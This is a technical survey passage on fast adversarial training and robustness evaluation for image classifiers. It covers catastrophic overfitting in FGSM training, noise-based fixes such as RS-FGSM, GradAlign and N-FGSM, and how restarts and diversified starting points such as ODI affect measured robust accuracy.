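*Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020) records this failure in a ResNet-18, a common image classifier, during 30 epochs of FGSM training on CIFAR-10. Around epoch 23, the model's accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while its accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. Evaluating the model only on the training attack would therefore have shown a large improvement. Models that fail in this way have a clean accuracy of about 85%, so FGSM was no longer lowering the model's accuracy.

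The loss surface changed just as abruptly. Before the collapse, PGD's average loss was never more than 1.05 times FGSM's, so the single step raised the loss nearly as much as PGD did. Andriushchenko and Flammarion also tracked gradient alignment, the average cosine similarity between the gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point in the box around it. It dropped from 0.95 to 0.05 within one epoch. After more than twenty epochs of apparently sound training, the model had reached the degenerate minimum that Tramèr and colleagues described.

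Andriushchenko and Flammarion reproduced the collapse even in a network with a single convolutional layer of four filters. One filter had become an edge detector that strongly amplified pixel noise, so a small random change to the input switched many of the network's units on or off and changed the gradient's direction. Setting that filter to zero raised the alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. In deep networks, they could not trace the collapse to particular filters.

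Catastrophic overfitting takes little compute to detect. Wong and colleagues ran a five-step PGD attack on one batch of training images and stopped training when accuracy under the attack suddenly fell. With early stopping, plain FGSM training reached a robust accuracy of 38.86% instead of zero, but clean accuracy was only 71.14% because the model had not finished learning.

### Does noise only shorten the perturbation?

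Wong and colleagues thought that noise helped by making the training examples more varied. FGSM and R+FGSM change each pixel by −ε, 0 or ε, so a network trained on them might learn to withstand only those changes. As evidence, they showed that PGD attacks on a collapsed network tended to change pixels by amounts between 0 and ε in either direction, which FGSM training examples never did.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested whether PGD training depends on the variety of its perturbations. They ran ten steps of PGD and then pushed every pixel's change to +ε or −ε, so the network trained only on corners of the box of allowed perturbations. Its robust accuracy was 50.64%, compared with 50.48% for ordinary PGD training, so well-chosen corners are evidently enough.

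They argued instead that noise helps by making the perturbation shorter. The reduction follows from the design of RS-FGSM. Let ε be the unit of length and consider a pixel with a positive gradient (the negative case is symmetrical). Before clipping, its change is uniform between α − 1 and α + 1. A fraction α/2 of this range lies above 1, and clipping moves all of it to exactly 1. The rest stays spread evenly between α − 1 and 1. The mean squared change is therefore

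α/2 + ½ ∫ z² dz, with z running from α − 1 to 1,

= α/2 + [1 − (α − 1)³]/6

= 1/3 + α²/2 − α³/6.

For a step of ε (α = 1), the formula gives 2/3, so the root-mean-square change per pixel is 0.82ε. The recommended step of 1.25ε gives 0.789, or a root-mean-square change of 0.89ε, compared with ε for FGSM. A step of 2ε gives exactly 1, because it moves every pixel to the edge of the allowed range whatever the noise was. The 16/255 row of the table uses this step, and training collapsed there even though the attack still computed its gradient at a random point.

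The calculation assumes that the noise in a pixel doesn't affect the sign of the gradient there, which is reasonable when the loss is close to linear. Shorter perturbations help because the error of the linear approximation grows roughly with the square of their length. If a training attack stays where the approximation is accurate, the model is less able to reduce its training loss through curvature.

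If only length matters, a shorter step without noise should work equally well. For ε = 8/255, 0.89ε is about 7/255, so Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained with plain FGSM at that step size. With early stopping, the model nearly matched RS-FGSM without any randomness (45.35% compared with 45.60%), while FGSM at the full 8/255 reached 36.35%.

Noise did not remove the problem either. In their experiments, it raised the largest budget at which training worked from 6/255 to 9/255, but robust accuracy was again 0% at 10/255.

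### GradAlign

Andriushchenko and Flammarion's remedy, GradAlign, penalises the loss of alignment directly. It trains on FGSM examples but adds the term

λ · [1 − cos(∇L(f(x), y), ∇L(f(x + η), y))]

to the loss, where η is uniform noise from the box and both gradients are with respect to the input. The term is zero if the gradient points the same way at both places. The weight λ has to grow with the budget. On CIFAR-10, they used 0.2 at 8/255 and 2.0 at 16/255.

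With GradAlign, FGSM training did not collapse on CIFAR-10 even at 32/255. However, training was about three times slower than with FGSM alone, because minimising a penalty that contains gradients requires differentiating through the gradient computation.

### Stronger noise without clipping

de Jorge, Bibi and colleagues (2022), in *Make Some Noise*, got similar results at no extra cost by using more noise. Their method, N-FGSM, treats the noise as a change to the training image, made before the attack begins:

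1. Draw η uniformly from [−k, k] for every pixel, with k = 2ε by default.
2. Form the noisy image x̃ = x + η.
3. Compute x′ = x̃ + α · sign(∇L(f(x̃), y)), with α = ε by default.
4. Update the model's parameters on x′, without clipping to the box around x.

A pixel can now move by up to 3ε. This is allowed because the perturbation budget restricts the attacker at test time, and developers may train on any images. *Fast Adversarial Training with Noise Augmentation* (2022) similarly proposed counting the noise as part of the image instead of the perturbation.

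The table gives the robust accuracy of ResNet-18 models on CIFAR-10 in experiments by de Jorge and colleagues. They tested each model against PGD with 50 steps and ten restarts, using the same perturbation budget as in training.

| Training method | 6/255 | 8/255 | 10/255 | 12/255 | 16/255 | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 56.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1 |
| RS-FGSM | 54.9% | 46.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1 |
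| GradAlign | 56.3% | 48.1% | 40.8% | 34.5% | 26.6% | 3 |
| N-FGSM | 56.6% | 48.1% | 41.6% | 36.4% | 27.7% | 1 |
| PGD, ten steps | 58.9% | 51.3% | 45.0% | 39.9% | 32.2% | 5.5 |

At 6/255, where plain FGSM still works, RS-FGSM is slightly worse, as expected from a weaker training attack. N-FGSM matches or slightly exceeds GradAlign throughout. Ten-step PGD remains ahead, by 2.2 points at 6/255 and 4.6 at 16/255, but each update takes eleven forward and backward passes, ten for the attack and one for the parameters, compared with two for FGSM. Even a multi-step attack can fail if it has too few steps. Two-step PGD training averaged 38.1% at 12/255 but only 22.9% at 14/255, with a standard deviation of 15.3 points, which suggests that some of the three runs collapsed.

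N-FGSM remained robust under AutoAttack, though its measured accuracy was lower. At 8/255, its robust accuracy was 44.4%, compared with 44.1% for GradAlign and zero for FGSM. N-FGSM's default settings also worked fairly well on other networks and datasets, although a few of the largest perturbation budgets needed stronger noise or a smaller step. GradAlign needed more adjustment. Andriushchenko and Flammarion had reported stable training for up to 200 epochs, but de Jorge and colleagues found that the standard λ of 0.2 did not prevent collapse on a longer training schedule, so they raised it to 0.632.

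### Length, noise and smoothing

N-FGSM is a problem for the argument that shorter perturbations keep training stable. It adds its step to its noise without clipping the result, so the mean squared change per pixel is k²/3 + α². At the default settings this is 7ε²/3, a root-mean-square change of 1.53ε. These perturbations are much longer than FGSM's, yet training on them stays stable where training on FGSM fails.

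The attack makes its linear approximation at the noisy image, and the distance it moves from there is ε per pixel, the same as in FGSM. Length therefore doesn't distinguish the two methods on this measure either. A shorter step can prevent collapse, as the 7/255 experiment showed, but it isn't the only thing that can.

Wong and colleagues' MNIST runs support this. Ignoring the limits on pixel values, the root-mean-square changes were 0.71ε for R+FGSM, 0.79ε for R+FGSM's noise with a full step, 0.66ε for uniform noise with a half step, and 0.82ε for uniform noise with a full step. Uniform noise with a full step, which made the largest changes, produced the most robust and most consistent networks.

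De Jorge and colleagues also tested how noise and step size interact. Without noise, FGSM training collapsed at 8/255 however large they made the step. With unclipped noise of up to ε, a step of 1.25ε gave 49.68%, but a step of 1.5ε gave zero. When they halved the noise, the 1.25ε step failed too. Gaussian noise with the same standard deviation gave almost the same results as uniform noise, so the strength of the noise relative to the step matters much more than the shape of its distribution.

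Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient Robust Training via Backward Smoothing*, had already offered an explanation that fits this pattern. They regarded the noise as a way of smoothing the loss. Instead of maximising L at a single point, the attack maximises its average over a noisy neighbourhood,

maximise E[L(f(x + δ + εξ), y)] over δ, with every entry of ξ uniform between −1 and 1.

An attack that draws one ξ and takes one gradient step roughly solves this problem. Averaging over ξ flattens narrow peaks and dips, which lets a gradient method take larger steps. More noise should then permit a larger step, as de Jorge and colleagues later found. The formula also lets the sum of δ and the noise reach 2ε, so it describes N-FGSM with k = ε better than RS-FGSM, which clips the sum.

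Chen and colleagues believed that RS-FGSM didn't smooth enough. They found that the noise alone barely changed the network's output probabilities compared with the full perturbation. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because random noise is nearly perpendicular to the gradient and would barely change the output even if it changed the gradient a lot. They also found RS-FGSM unstable with a conventional learning-rate schedule. Over ten runs, a step size of 10/255 produced the best single model but a low average, and 8/255 was more reliable.

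"Efficient Robust Training via Backward Smoothing" assumed that the noise had to stay inside the box, so it looked for a better starting point there. Its method adds random noise to the network's logits, then takes one gradient step to find an allowed input that roughly produces the noisy logits. A second gradient step from that input creates the training example. The paper applied this to TRADES, a form of adversarial training that penalises the difference between a model's outputs on clean and attacked images, and reported robustness similar to the original's in about a third of the training time.

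Smoothing fits most of these results, but no experiment here separates its effect from the ordinary benefits of training on noisy images. The ImageNet results also conflict. At 6/255, Andriushchenko and Flammarion saw RS-FGSM training collapse after three epochs, while plain FGSM training did not. De Jorge and colleagues saw the reverse, with robust accuracies of 16.5% for RS-FGSM and 0.08% for FGSM. Their training schedules differed, and Andriushchenko and Flammarion lacked the resources to repeat the runs with other seeds, so the conflict may also be partly due to chance.

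### Learned and stored starting points

Later methods often replace the noise with a starting point that contains information about the image. *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (You and Lee, 2025) describes three approaches. FGSM-SDI trains a second network to generate a starting perturbation for each image. FGSM-PGI and FGSM-PGK store each image's perturbation from an earlier epoch and start from it when the image comes up again. FGSM-UAP keeps a small set of universal perturbations, which work on many images.

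Each stored starting point belongs to the image it will perturb, unlike those in the "previous batch" row of Wong and colleagues' table. Each epoch's gradient step can therefore build on the previous one, a little like PGD spread over all of training. The drawback is the memory required. At four bytes per value, storing one perturbation per image takes about 0.6 gigabytes for CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images of 3,072 values each. For ImageNet's 1.28 million images at 224 × 224 pixels, it would take about 770 gigabytes, which explains the appeal of a small shared set.

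Other remedies change the loss function instead of the starting point. Guided adversarial training (GAT) adds a term to the loss to give the attack a better gradient direction. De Jorge and colleagues found that GAT with its usual noise collapsed at larger budgets, averaging 14.9% robust accuracy at 12/255, but reached 38.7% when combined with N-FGSM. At 8/255, the combination reached 51.8%, about the same as ten-step PGD training (51.3%), although its clean accuracy was 2.4 points lower.

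You and Lee's own contribution is a loss that is never smaller than the cross-entropy at the attacked image. If z is the vector of logits for the clean image, z′ the vector for the attacked one, and g the gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to the logits at z, the loss is

L(z) + g · (z′ − z) + ¼‖z′ − z‖².

The first term rewards accuracy on clean images, and the last penalises any change in the logits, including changes that don't yet cause an error. For example, suppose a two-class model has logits (2, 0) on a clean image of the first class and (0.5, 1) after the attack. The three terms are 0.13, 0.30 and 0.81, a total of 1.24, while the cross-entropy at the attacked image is 0.97. You and Lee report that replacing the usual loss with this one made existing fast methods more robust and smoothed the loss surface. But the bound applies only to the perturbation that the attack found,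 so if a single step misses a much worse point in the box, the loss there can exceed the bound.

RS-FGSM has become a standard baseline. *SORA* (2026), which proposes a second-order attack for fast adversarial training, specifies it with the 2020 settings of ε = 8/255 and α = 10/255. The version of GradAlign in *SORA* trains on RS-FGSM examples instead of plain FGSM ones and keeps λ at 0.2 for every network and dataset. De Jorge and colleagues had to raise λ to prevent collapse on CIFAR-100 with a larger network, so a fixed value may make GradAlign look weaker than it is.

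## Random restarts and better-spread starting points

RS-FGSM draws a new random start each time an image comes up in training. An attack used to measure robustness can run many times on the same image, each time from a different start, as Mądry and colleagues did to test their networks. Each run of PGD starts from uniform noise across the whole budget, as RS-FGSM does, and then takes the usual projected gradient steps.

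An image counts as broken if any run succeeds. *ME-Net* (2019), which proposes a defence, applies the same rule by counting the classifier as successful only if none of the n attacks fools it. *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) checks for an error after every step of every run. This catches adversarial examples that PGD reaches and then leaves as it increases the surrogate loss. In most papers, "20 restarts" means 20 runs, including the first.

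### The arithmetic of restarts

For one image, let p be the chance that a single run succeeds. With uniform starts, p is the share of the box from which the attack reaches an error. If nothing else in the model or the attack is random, the runs are independent. One run fails with probability 1 − p, and all n runs fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

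(On a classifier that is itself random, repetition also produces errors by chance, and *Boosting Adversarial Robustness using Feature Level Stochastic Smoothing* (2023) notes that its classifier would eventually reject even a clean image.)

The formula applies to a single image. For a test set, the spread of p across images matters a great deal. Suppose the model correctly classifies 100 images before the attack, and the attack can never break 50 of them, usually breaks each of 40 others, and rarely breaks any of the remaining ten. The table gives the expected number of images that survive.

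| Images | p | After 1 run | After 10 runs | After 100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| 40 | 0.9 | 4.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 10 | 0.05 | 9.5 | 6.0 | 0.1 |
| All 100 | | 63.5 | 56.0 | 50.1 |

The attack succeeds on the 40 easy images within the first few restarts, and all later successes come from the ten hard ones. It fails on the other 50 however many restarts it uses. Some of these may be robust, while others may have adversarial examples that the attack can't reach from any starting point, for instance because its surrogate loss leads it in the wrong direction everywhere in the box. Running more restarts doesn't distinguish between these two groups.

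Using the average p of 0.365 for every image would instead give a very different answer, with only about 1% of images surviving ten runs.

To have a 95% chance of breaking an image, the attack needs roughly 3/p runs. That is 59 runs for p = 0.05 and almost 3,000 for p = 0.001.

A flat curve of accuracy against restarts is easy to misread. Researchers often double the number of restarts and, if accuracy barely moves, conclude that the attack has converged. Let p be the chance that a single run breaks an image, and s the chance that the image survives the first n runs. The chance that it survives the first n runs but not the next n is s(1 − s), which is largest when s is one half, or when p is about 0.7/n. Going from 10 to 20 runs is therefore a good test for images with p near 0.07. An image with p = 0.001 has only about a 1% chance of being broken in the extra ten runs, so a test set could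 contain many such images even when the curve looks flat.

### How much the final losses vary

Mądry and colleagues tested whether different starting points lead PGD to different results. They ran it from 100,000 random points in the box around each of five MNIST and five CIFAR-10 images until the loss levelled off. They did this for both normally and adversarially trained networks.

For each image and network, the final losses were close together, with no outliers. The end points, however, were about as far apart as random points in the box, and the angle between two perturbations was close to 90°. On a straight line between two end points, the loss dipped in the middle but stayed well above its value at a random point. So the box seemed to contain a great many separate local maxima with nearly the same loss.

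From this they conjectured that PGD is close to the best possible attack using only gradients, and that a network robust to PGD would also resist other gradient-based attacks. They acknowledged that isolated, much higher peaks could exist. If 100,000 runs found none on an image, such peaks probably attract less than about 0.003% of starting points, too few to matter when using PGD from uniform starts. But an attack that chooses its starts or steps differently could still find them.

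Similar losses don't guarantee similar predictions. If an image's loss peaks lie close to the decision boundary, a tiny difference in loss determines whether the model misclassifies it. On the adversarially trained MNIST network, accuracy fell from 93.2% after one run of 40 steps to 90.4% after 20 runs, so restarts caused errors on another 280 of the 10,000 test images even though the losses in the experiment had been so concentrated. In a similar check, *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) found two images whose final loss did vary from one start to the next.

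### Logit pairing

The clearest case of restarts changing the assessment of defences involves three related methods. In *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018) trained networks to produce similar logits for pairs of images. Adversarial logit pairing (ALP) pairs each image with its attacked version, while clean logit pairing (CLP) uses pairs of unattacked images. A third method, logit squeezing (LSQ), penalises large logits. CLP and LSQ need no attack during training, so they take little extra compute. Kannan and colleagues reported that ALP raised accuracy on ImageNet under white-box PGD from 1.5% to 27.9%.

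Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018), in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, trained their own logit pairing models and attacked 1,000 test images with increasing effort. On MNIST, the attacks could change each pixel by up to 76.5 of 255 brightness levels (ε = 0.3). The default attack took 40 steps of 2.55 levels from one start. The second took 200 steps of 50 levels, also from one start, and the third repeated the second from 10,000 starts.

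| MNIST model | Default attack | Larger and more steps | The same, 10,000 starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| CLP | 62.4% | 29.1% | 4.1% |
| LSQ | 70.6% | 39.0% | 5.0% |
| ALP without adversarial training | 96.0% | 93.8% | 88.9% |
| Adversarial training | 95.2% | 92.7% | 88.0% |
| Adversarial training with ALP | 96.6% | 93.8% | 85.7% |

Logit squeezing, a defence that takes little compute, protected hardly any images once the attack used better step settings and restarts, though it appears to protect most of them under the default attack. Each change accounted for about half of the drop, so neither alone would have been enough to expose the model fully.

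The default settings are weak partly because the steps are too small. Forty steps of 2.55 levels can move a pixel by at most 102 levels, but the box is 153 levels wide, so a run that starts near one edge can't reach the other. The larger steps remove this limit and can also jump over small dips in the loss.

Mosbach and colleagues plotted the loss around several images and found many local peaks for the CLP model, which would trap an attack with small steps. They also recorded the final loss of all 10,000 runs on individual images and compared it with a reference value of −ln(0.1), about 2.3. Above this value, the model is certainly wrong, because the right class has a probability below 0.1 and at least one of the other nine must have more. Most runs exceeded this loss on some images, but only a few out of thousands did on others, so an attack with a handful of restarts would usually have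 failed on those images.

The ranking at the top of the table also changed. Adversarial training with ALP led plain adversarial training by 1.4 points under the default attack and trailed it by 2.3 points under the strongest one. With 1,000 images, chance could explain either gap, so these results give no clear evidence that ALP helped.

On CIFAR-10, at a budget of 16 levels, LSQ's accuracy fell from 27.0% to 7.0% when the attack used larger and more steps, and then to 1.7% with 100 starts. Most of that drop came from the steps. Under targeted attacks, the accuracy of a model that Kannan and colleagues released for Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, fell from 31.8% to 10.0% and then to 3.6%. Mosbach and colleagues recommend searching over step sizes and numbers of steps as well as running many restarts. They did the search first, which makes sense because better steps raise p for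 every later run.

*Label Smoothing and Logit Squeezing* (2019) defended the approach a year later and reported that the accuracy of its CIFAR-10 model levelled off at nine restarts. This plateau is weak evidence for the defence. If a single run succeeds on an image with probability p = 0.1, there is a 39% chance that all nine runs fail, and at p = 0.01 the chance is 91%. A closely related form of the defence had already failed against 100 starts.

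### Restarts on adversarially trained models

Adversarially trained models lose much less accuracy to restarts, at least at first. Carmon and colleagues trained a large CIFAR-10 network with 500,000 extra images and attacked it with 40 PGD steps per run. Its robust accuracy fell from 62.7% with two restarts to 62.5% with four or six, 62.4% with eight to 12, and 62.3% with 14 to 20. Going from five to 20 restarts lowered accuracy by about 0.2 points, or 20 images in the test set of 10,000. Repeating the same attack changed the result by only about 0.05 points, so this small decline is probably real.

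The number and size of the steps mattered more than restarts, with accuracy ranging from 62.5% to 63.4% across step settings when five restarts were used. *ME-Net* reports a somewhat larger effect of restarts for the CIFAR-10 model of Mądry and colleagues, whose accuracy fell from 43.8% to 43.3% and then 41.9% across three restart settings with 100 steps.

A much larger number of restarts gave a different result. Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika (2019), in *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty*, adversarially trained a network first on small ImageNet images and then on CIFAR-10. Its accuracy was 57.4% under 20-step PGD and 57.2% under 100 steps without restarts. When Mosbach independently tested the network with 100 steps and 1,000 restarts, its accuracy fell to 52.9%.

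He used only 1,000 test images, which adds a sampling uncertainty of about 1.6 points either way. The drop of 4.3 points is larger than that, but its exact size is unclear, and his attack may have differed from the original in other settings. Carmon and colleagues also attacked this network, with 40 steps and five restarts, and got 57.7%, so their five restarts found nothing that a single run had missed.

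Both results can be right under this formula. Suppose that 4.3% of a test set has p = 0.005. Expected accuracy would fall by only 0.3 points between five and 20 restarts, close to what Carmon and colleagues saw on their own network, but by another 3.9 points between 20 and 1,000. Carmon and colleagues warned that many more steps or restarts could lower their figure further. A curve that is flat up to 20 restarts is therefore not enough to compare two defences whose accuracies differ by a point or two.

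Running 1,000 restarts takes a lot of compute, and evaluators often use far fewer. Durgule's 2026 experiments used three runs per image. Three runs will almost always break an image if each run succeeds with probability p = 0.9, but only 14% of the time if p = 0.05. AutoAttack gets its variety by combining different attacks instead of repeating one thousands of times.

### Why random starts can be too similar

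One reason that restarts find so little is that random pixels barely change a network's output. Suppose that one logit is linear in the image, that its gradient has d entries of equal size a, and that the noise is uniform between −ε and ε. The contributions of the pixels mostly cancel, so the logit typically changes by

εa√(d/3).

A step along the gradient's sign changes the logit by εad, because the effects of the individual pixel changes add up instead of cancelling. This is √(3d) times the typical change from a random start, or 96 times for a CIFAR-10 image, where d is 3,072. For this classifier, a random start can therefore be far from the original image in pixels but change the logit only about 1% as much as a gradient-sign step.

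Tashiro, Song and Ermon (2020), in *Diversity Can Be Transferred*, measured the effect on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network. They drew ten random starts for each of 100 images and found that the average distance between the resulting logit vectors was 0.38. Two PGD steps from each start raised this distance only to 0.43, because PGD pushes all the starts towards the same goal.

Their remedy, output-diversified initialisation (ODI), picks a random direction in the space of logits and moves the image that way before the attack starts. If z(x) is the vector of C logits, one restart works as follows:

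1. Draw x₀ uniformly from the box and draw C random weights w, each uniform between −1 and 1.
2. Repeat xₖ₊₁ = Π[xₖ + η · sign(∇ₓ(w · z(xₖ)))] for a few steps, usually two with η = ε.
3. Start PGD, or another attack, from the last point.

Every restart draws new weights. For example, if the weights for a three-class model are w = (0.8, −0.5, 0.1), the first two steps are meant to raise 0.8z₁ − 0.5z₂ + 0.1z₃. They mainly push the image towards class 1 and away from class 2. This is a useful start if class 2 is correct, but if class 1 is correct, the attack begins by making the model more confident in the right answer.

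Two steps of size ε can move a pixel across the whole box. If the gradient's signs stay the same for both steps, every pixel ends at the edge of its range regardless of x₀. The variety therefore comes mostly from the C random weights and very little from the thousands of random pixels.

ODI raised the average distance between logit vectors about 17-fold, from 0.38 to 6.41. Starts with more varied logits don't necessarily lead to more errors, so Tashiro and colleagues also compared the strength of the attacks. They replaced the first two PGD steps with two ODI steps to keep the number of gradient computations the same. They used 20 restarts and the margin loss, which is the highest wrong-class logit minus the right-class logit.

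| Model | Steps per run | PGD from uniform starts | PGD with ODI |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, adversarial training | 40 | 90.31% | 90.21% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 20 | 46.06% | 44.45% |
| ImageNet, feature denoising | 50 | 43.5% | 42.3% |

The gain is small on MNIST and more than a percentage point on the other two. Tashiro and colleagues suggest this is because the larger networks are less linear, so spread in the pixels translates less well into spread in the logits. The number and size of the ODI steps made almost no difference. On another CIFAR-10 network, average accuracy stayed between 44.42% and 44.47% for every setting they tried from two to 16 steps.

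ODI needs restarts to work. Its first run was sometimes worse than a run started from plain noise, because a random direction can lead to a poor local peak. Over several runs, at least one direction was usually useful.

Tashiro and colleagues also attacked six published CIFAR-10 defences. Compared with a single run, twenty uniform starts lowered the measured accuracy of five defences by 0.4 to 0.8 points and that of the sixth by 3.2 points. ODI lowered it by another 0.8 to 4.5 points on the five and by another 17.0 points on the sixth, from 56.49% to 39.52%. The sixth defence ranked third with uniform starts but last with ODI. Its relatively large drop under uniform starts was a sign that the single run had overestimated its robustness, but those starts still missed most of the adversarial examples that ODI found.

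These results also qualify Mądry and colleagues' finding that final losses are narrowly spread. When Tashiro and colleagues attacked one CIFAR-10 image 100 times, the final losses varied more with ODI than with uniform starts. One image is weak evidence, but together with the results on the six defences, it suggests that the spread is narrow partly because uniform starts are so similar.

### Using earlier runs to choose the next start

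ODI draws its directions without regard to the model's weaknesses. Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack*, tested whether some directions work better than others. They ran ODI with 50 restarts on 11 defended models and examined the weights w used in the successful runs. If all directions had been equally good, the average weight on each class would have been near zero, but each model had its own bias.

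For some models, successful runs tended to have a negative weight on the right class and a positive weight on the class the model ended up predicting, as one would expect from a start that already leads towards the error. For other models, the weight on the right class was positive, so the better starts first made the right answer stronger. Liu and colleagues suspected gradient masking in these models. A start that moves away from the goal can help if the gradient near the image is misleading, much as a random step helped R+FGSM.

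Adaptive AutoAttack uses ordinary random directions for the first run. It then adds up each class's weights from the runs that produced adversarial examples and records the sign of each total. In later runs, it draws the correct class's weight from −0.5 to 0.1 if that class's total was negative and from −0.1 to 0.5 if it was positive. It also picks one incorrect class at random and gives it a weight of 0.8 or −0.8, matching the sign of that class's total. The remaining weights are random as before, which keeps some variety in the starting points.

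The second idea in Adaptive AutoAttack is to stop attacking images that seem unlikely to be broken. In the example with 100 images, about 56 remain unbroken after ten runs, and 50 of those can never be broken, so almost 90% of the next run's computation would be wasted. Since p is unknown, the attack uses the loss to decide which images to drop. Liu and colleagues found that the images their attack eventually broke tended to have higher margin losses than the rest, increasingly so as the attack went on. Before each restart, they therefore drop the remaining images with the lowest losses, a larger share each time, and spend more steps on the others.

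An abandoned image still counts as correctly classified, so the measured accuracy remains a valid upper bound on robust accuracy. However, a masked model may have a low loss until an adversarial example appears, which would lead the attack to abandon the wrong images. Liu and colleagues report that, on nearly 50 defended models, their method reached a lower robust accuracy than existing methods in every case, with about a tenth of the iterations. They compared the whole method, so the result doesn't separate the effect of the starting points from that of dropping images.

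In *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, Croce and Hein (2019) use earlier runs to set how far from the original image the next run starts. Their attack, FAB, searches for the smallest perturbation that causes an error. At each step it approximates the decision boundary by a flat surface and moves towards it, with a bias towards the original image. When it finds an error, it moves a tenth of the way back to the original image and continues from there.

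The first run starts at the image itself. Every later run starts at a random point whose distance from the image is

½ · min(u, ε),

where u is the size of the best adversarial perturbation so far. If the budget is 8/255 and the first run finds nothing, the second starts at a distance of 4/255. If the second finds a perturbation of 6/255, the third starts at 3/255. Only a perturbation smaller than 6/255 would now be an improvement, so the search has no reason to start further out. PGD looks for any error within the budget and has no such reason to move its starts inwards.

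Croce and Hein tested FAB on six MNIST and CIFAR-10 models at five budgets for each of three norms. The ℓ1 norm in the table is the sum of the absolute pixel changes. The figures are average robust accuracies.

| Norm | FAB, 10 runs | FAB, 100 runs | PGD, 100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 46.18% | 45.47% | 46.07% |
| ℓ2 | 36.41% | 35.57% | 44.94% |
| ℓ1 | 33.26% | 29.46% | 49.51% |

Ten times as many runs lowered the average by less than a point for ℓ∞ and ℓ2, but by 3.8 points for ℓ1. For ℓ2 and ℓ1, changing the attack made a much bigger difference than adding restarts, and FAB with ten runs was already well ahead of PGD with 100. One FAB iteration needs three passes through the network and one PGD iteration needs two, so Croce and Hein gave PGD 1.5 times as many iterations to equalize the computation per run. For ℓ∞, some failures don't show up in the averages. In the worst of the 30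 cases, FAB with 100 runs was 17.1 points behind the best attack, compared with 10.7 for PGD.

### More steps or more restarts

If an evaluator can afford B gradient computations per image, and each run takes T steps, the attack gets B/T runs. Let p(T) be the chance that a run of T steps succeeds. The overall chance is

1 − (1 − p(T))^(B/T).

For example, suppose that one run breaks a hard image with probability p = 0.02 at 20 steps, 0.06 at 40 and 0.10 at 200, and that the total budget is B = 200 steps. Ten runs of 20 steps then break the image with a probability of 18%, five runs of 40 steps with 27%, and one run of 200 steps with 10%. The best length lies between very short runs, which stop too early, and very long ones, which waste steps after the loss has levelled off. It depends on the image and the model.

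The 40-step runs in Mądry and colleagues' MNIST results are too short. With a step size of 0.01, they can move at most 0.4 in a box that is 0.6 wide, the same limit as in the logit-pairing tests. One run of 40 steps left 93.2% accuracy. Using 100 steps instead lowered accuracy by 1.4 points, to 91.8%, with 60 more gradients. Using 20 runs of 40 steps lowered it by 2.8 points but took 760 more gradients. The strongest combination, 20 runs of 100 steps, left 89.3%.

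The CIFAR-10 figures from Carmon and colleagues come closer to comparing equal amounts of computation. At their best step size, two runs of 40 steps (80 gradients) left 62.7% accuracy, while five runs of 20 steps (100 gradients) left 62.9%, so fewer, longer runs were slightly better despite using less computation. Going beyond 40 steps gave no further gain, since five runs of 60 steps left the same 62.5% as five runs of 40. On the network of Hendrycks and colleagues, 100 steps were hardly better than 20, so restarts were the better use of extra computation.

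Better starting points and step settings can reduce the number of gradients an attack needs far more than a good split between steps and restarts can. With ODI and a step size that shrinks during the run, Tashiro and colleagues reduced the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model to 44.00% with 20 runs of 150 steps, or 3,000 gradients per image. The best earlier result they cite is 44.03%, from an attack that aims at a different wrong class in each restart and used 180,000 gradients per image, 60 times as many. Even their untuned attack, with 400 gradients, reduced accuracy to 44.45%, slightly below the 44.51% that a tuned PGD attack reached with 180,000.

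Variety can also come from the steps themselves. *Diversified Adversarial Attacks based on Conjugate Gradient Method* (2022) proposes ACG, which replaces the gradient in each step with a conjugate gradient, a classical search direction that combines the new gradient with the previous direction. ACG moves by the sign of this combination, so its steps can differ from those the local gradient alone would give, and it searches more of the box than APGD, a version of PGD that reduces its step size automatically.

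The paper tested whether ACG still needs random starts. Five 100-step runs from random points had almost the same success rate as a single 500-step run with no randomness. The paper concludes that the variety in ACG's search comes from its search direction rather than its starting points. The result fits this explanation, but it would also arise if five starts and a longer run helped this attack about equally. Comparing ACG with a single 500-step run of APGD would help separate these explanations.

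*Enhancing Output Diversity Improves Conjugate Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks* (2024) takes a similar approach with ReACG, which modifies ACG's search direction to make the outputs more varied during the search. The paper contrasts ReACG with ODI and with attacks that change their target class, both of which rely on several restarts to vary the outputs. It also argues for improving single attacks even though ensembles such as AutoAttack are stronger, because an ensemble's strength depends on the attacks in it.

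## Averaging gradients over noise

A random start uses noise once, before the first gradient step. After that, the attack follows the model's gradient at whatever point it has reached. Noise averaging draws fresh noise at every step and uses it only to measure the gradient. At the current point xₜ, the attack makes m noisy copies of the image, computes the gradient at each, and takes the mean:

Gₜ = (1/m) · [∇L(f(xₜ + ξ₁), y) + … + ∇L(f(xₜ + ξₘ), y)],

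xₜ₊₁ = Π[xₜ + α · sign(Gₜ)].

Every entry of each ξ is a separate draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The noise never becomes part of the image, so it uses none of the perturbation budget, and the copies may lie outside the box. Each step takes m gradient computations instead of one.

The gradient of an average equals the average of the gradients, so Gₜ estimates the gradient of a smoothed loss,

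L_σ(x) = E[L(f(x + ξ), y)].

Chen and colleagues described noisy single-step training as a rough version of this smoothing, with one draw per image.

### A loss with a ripple

Suppose an attack can change one pixel by an amount δ between −0.10 and 0.10, and the loss is

L(δ) = 0.2 sin(10δ) + 0.02 sin(500δ).

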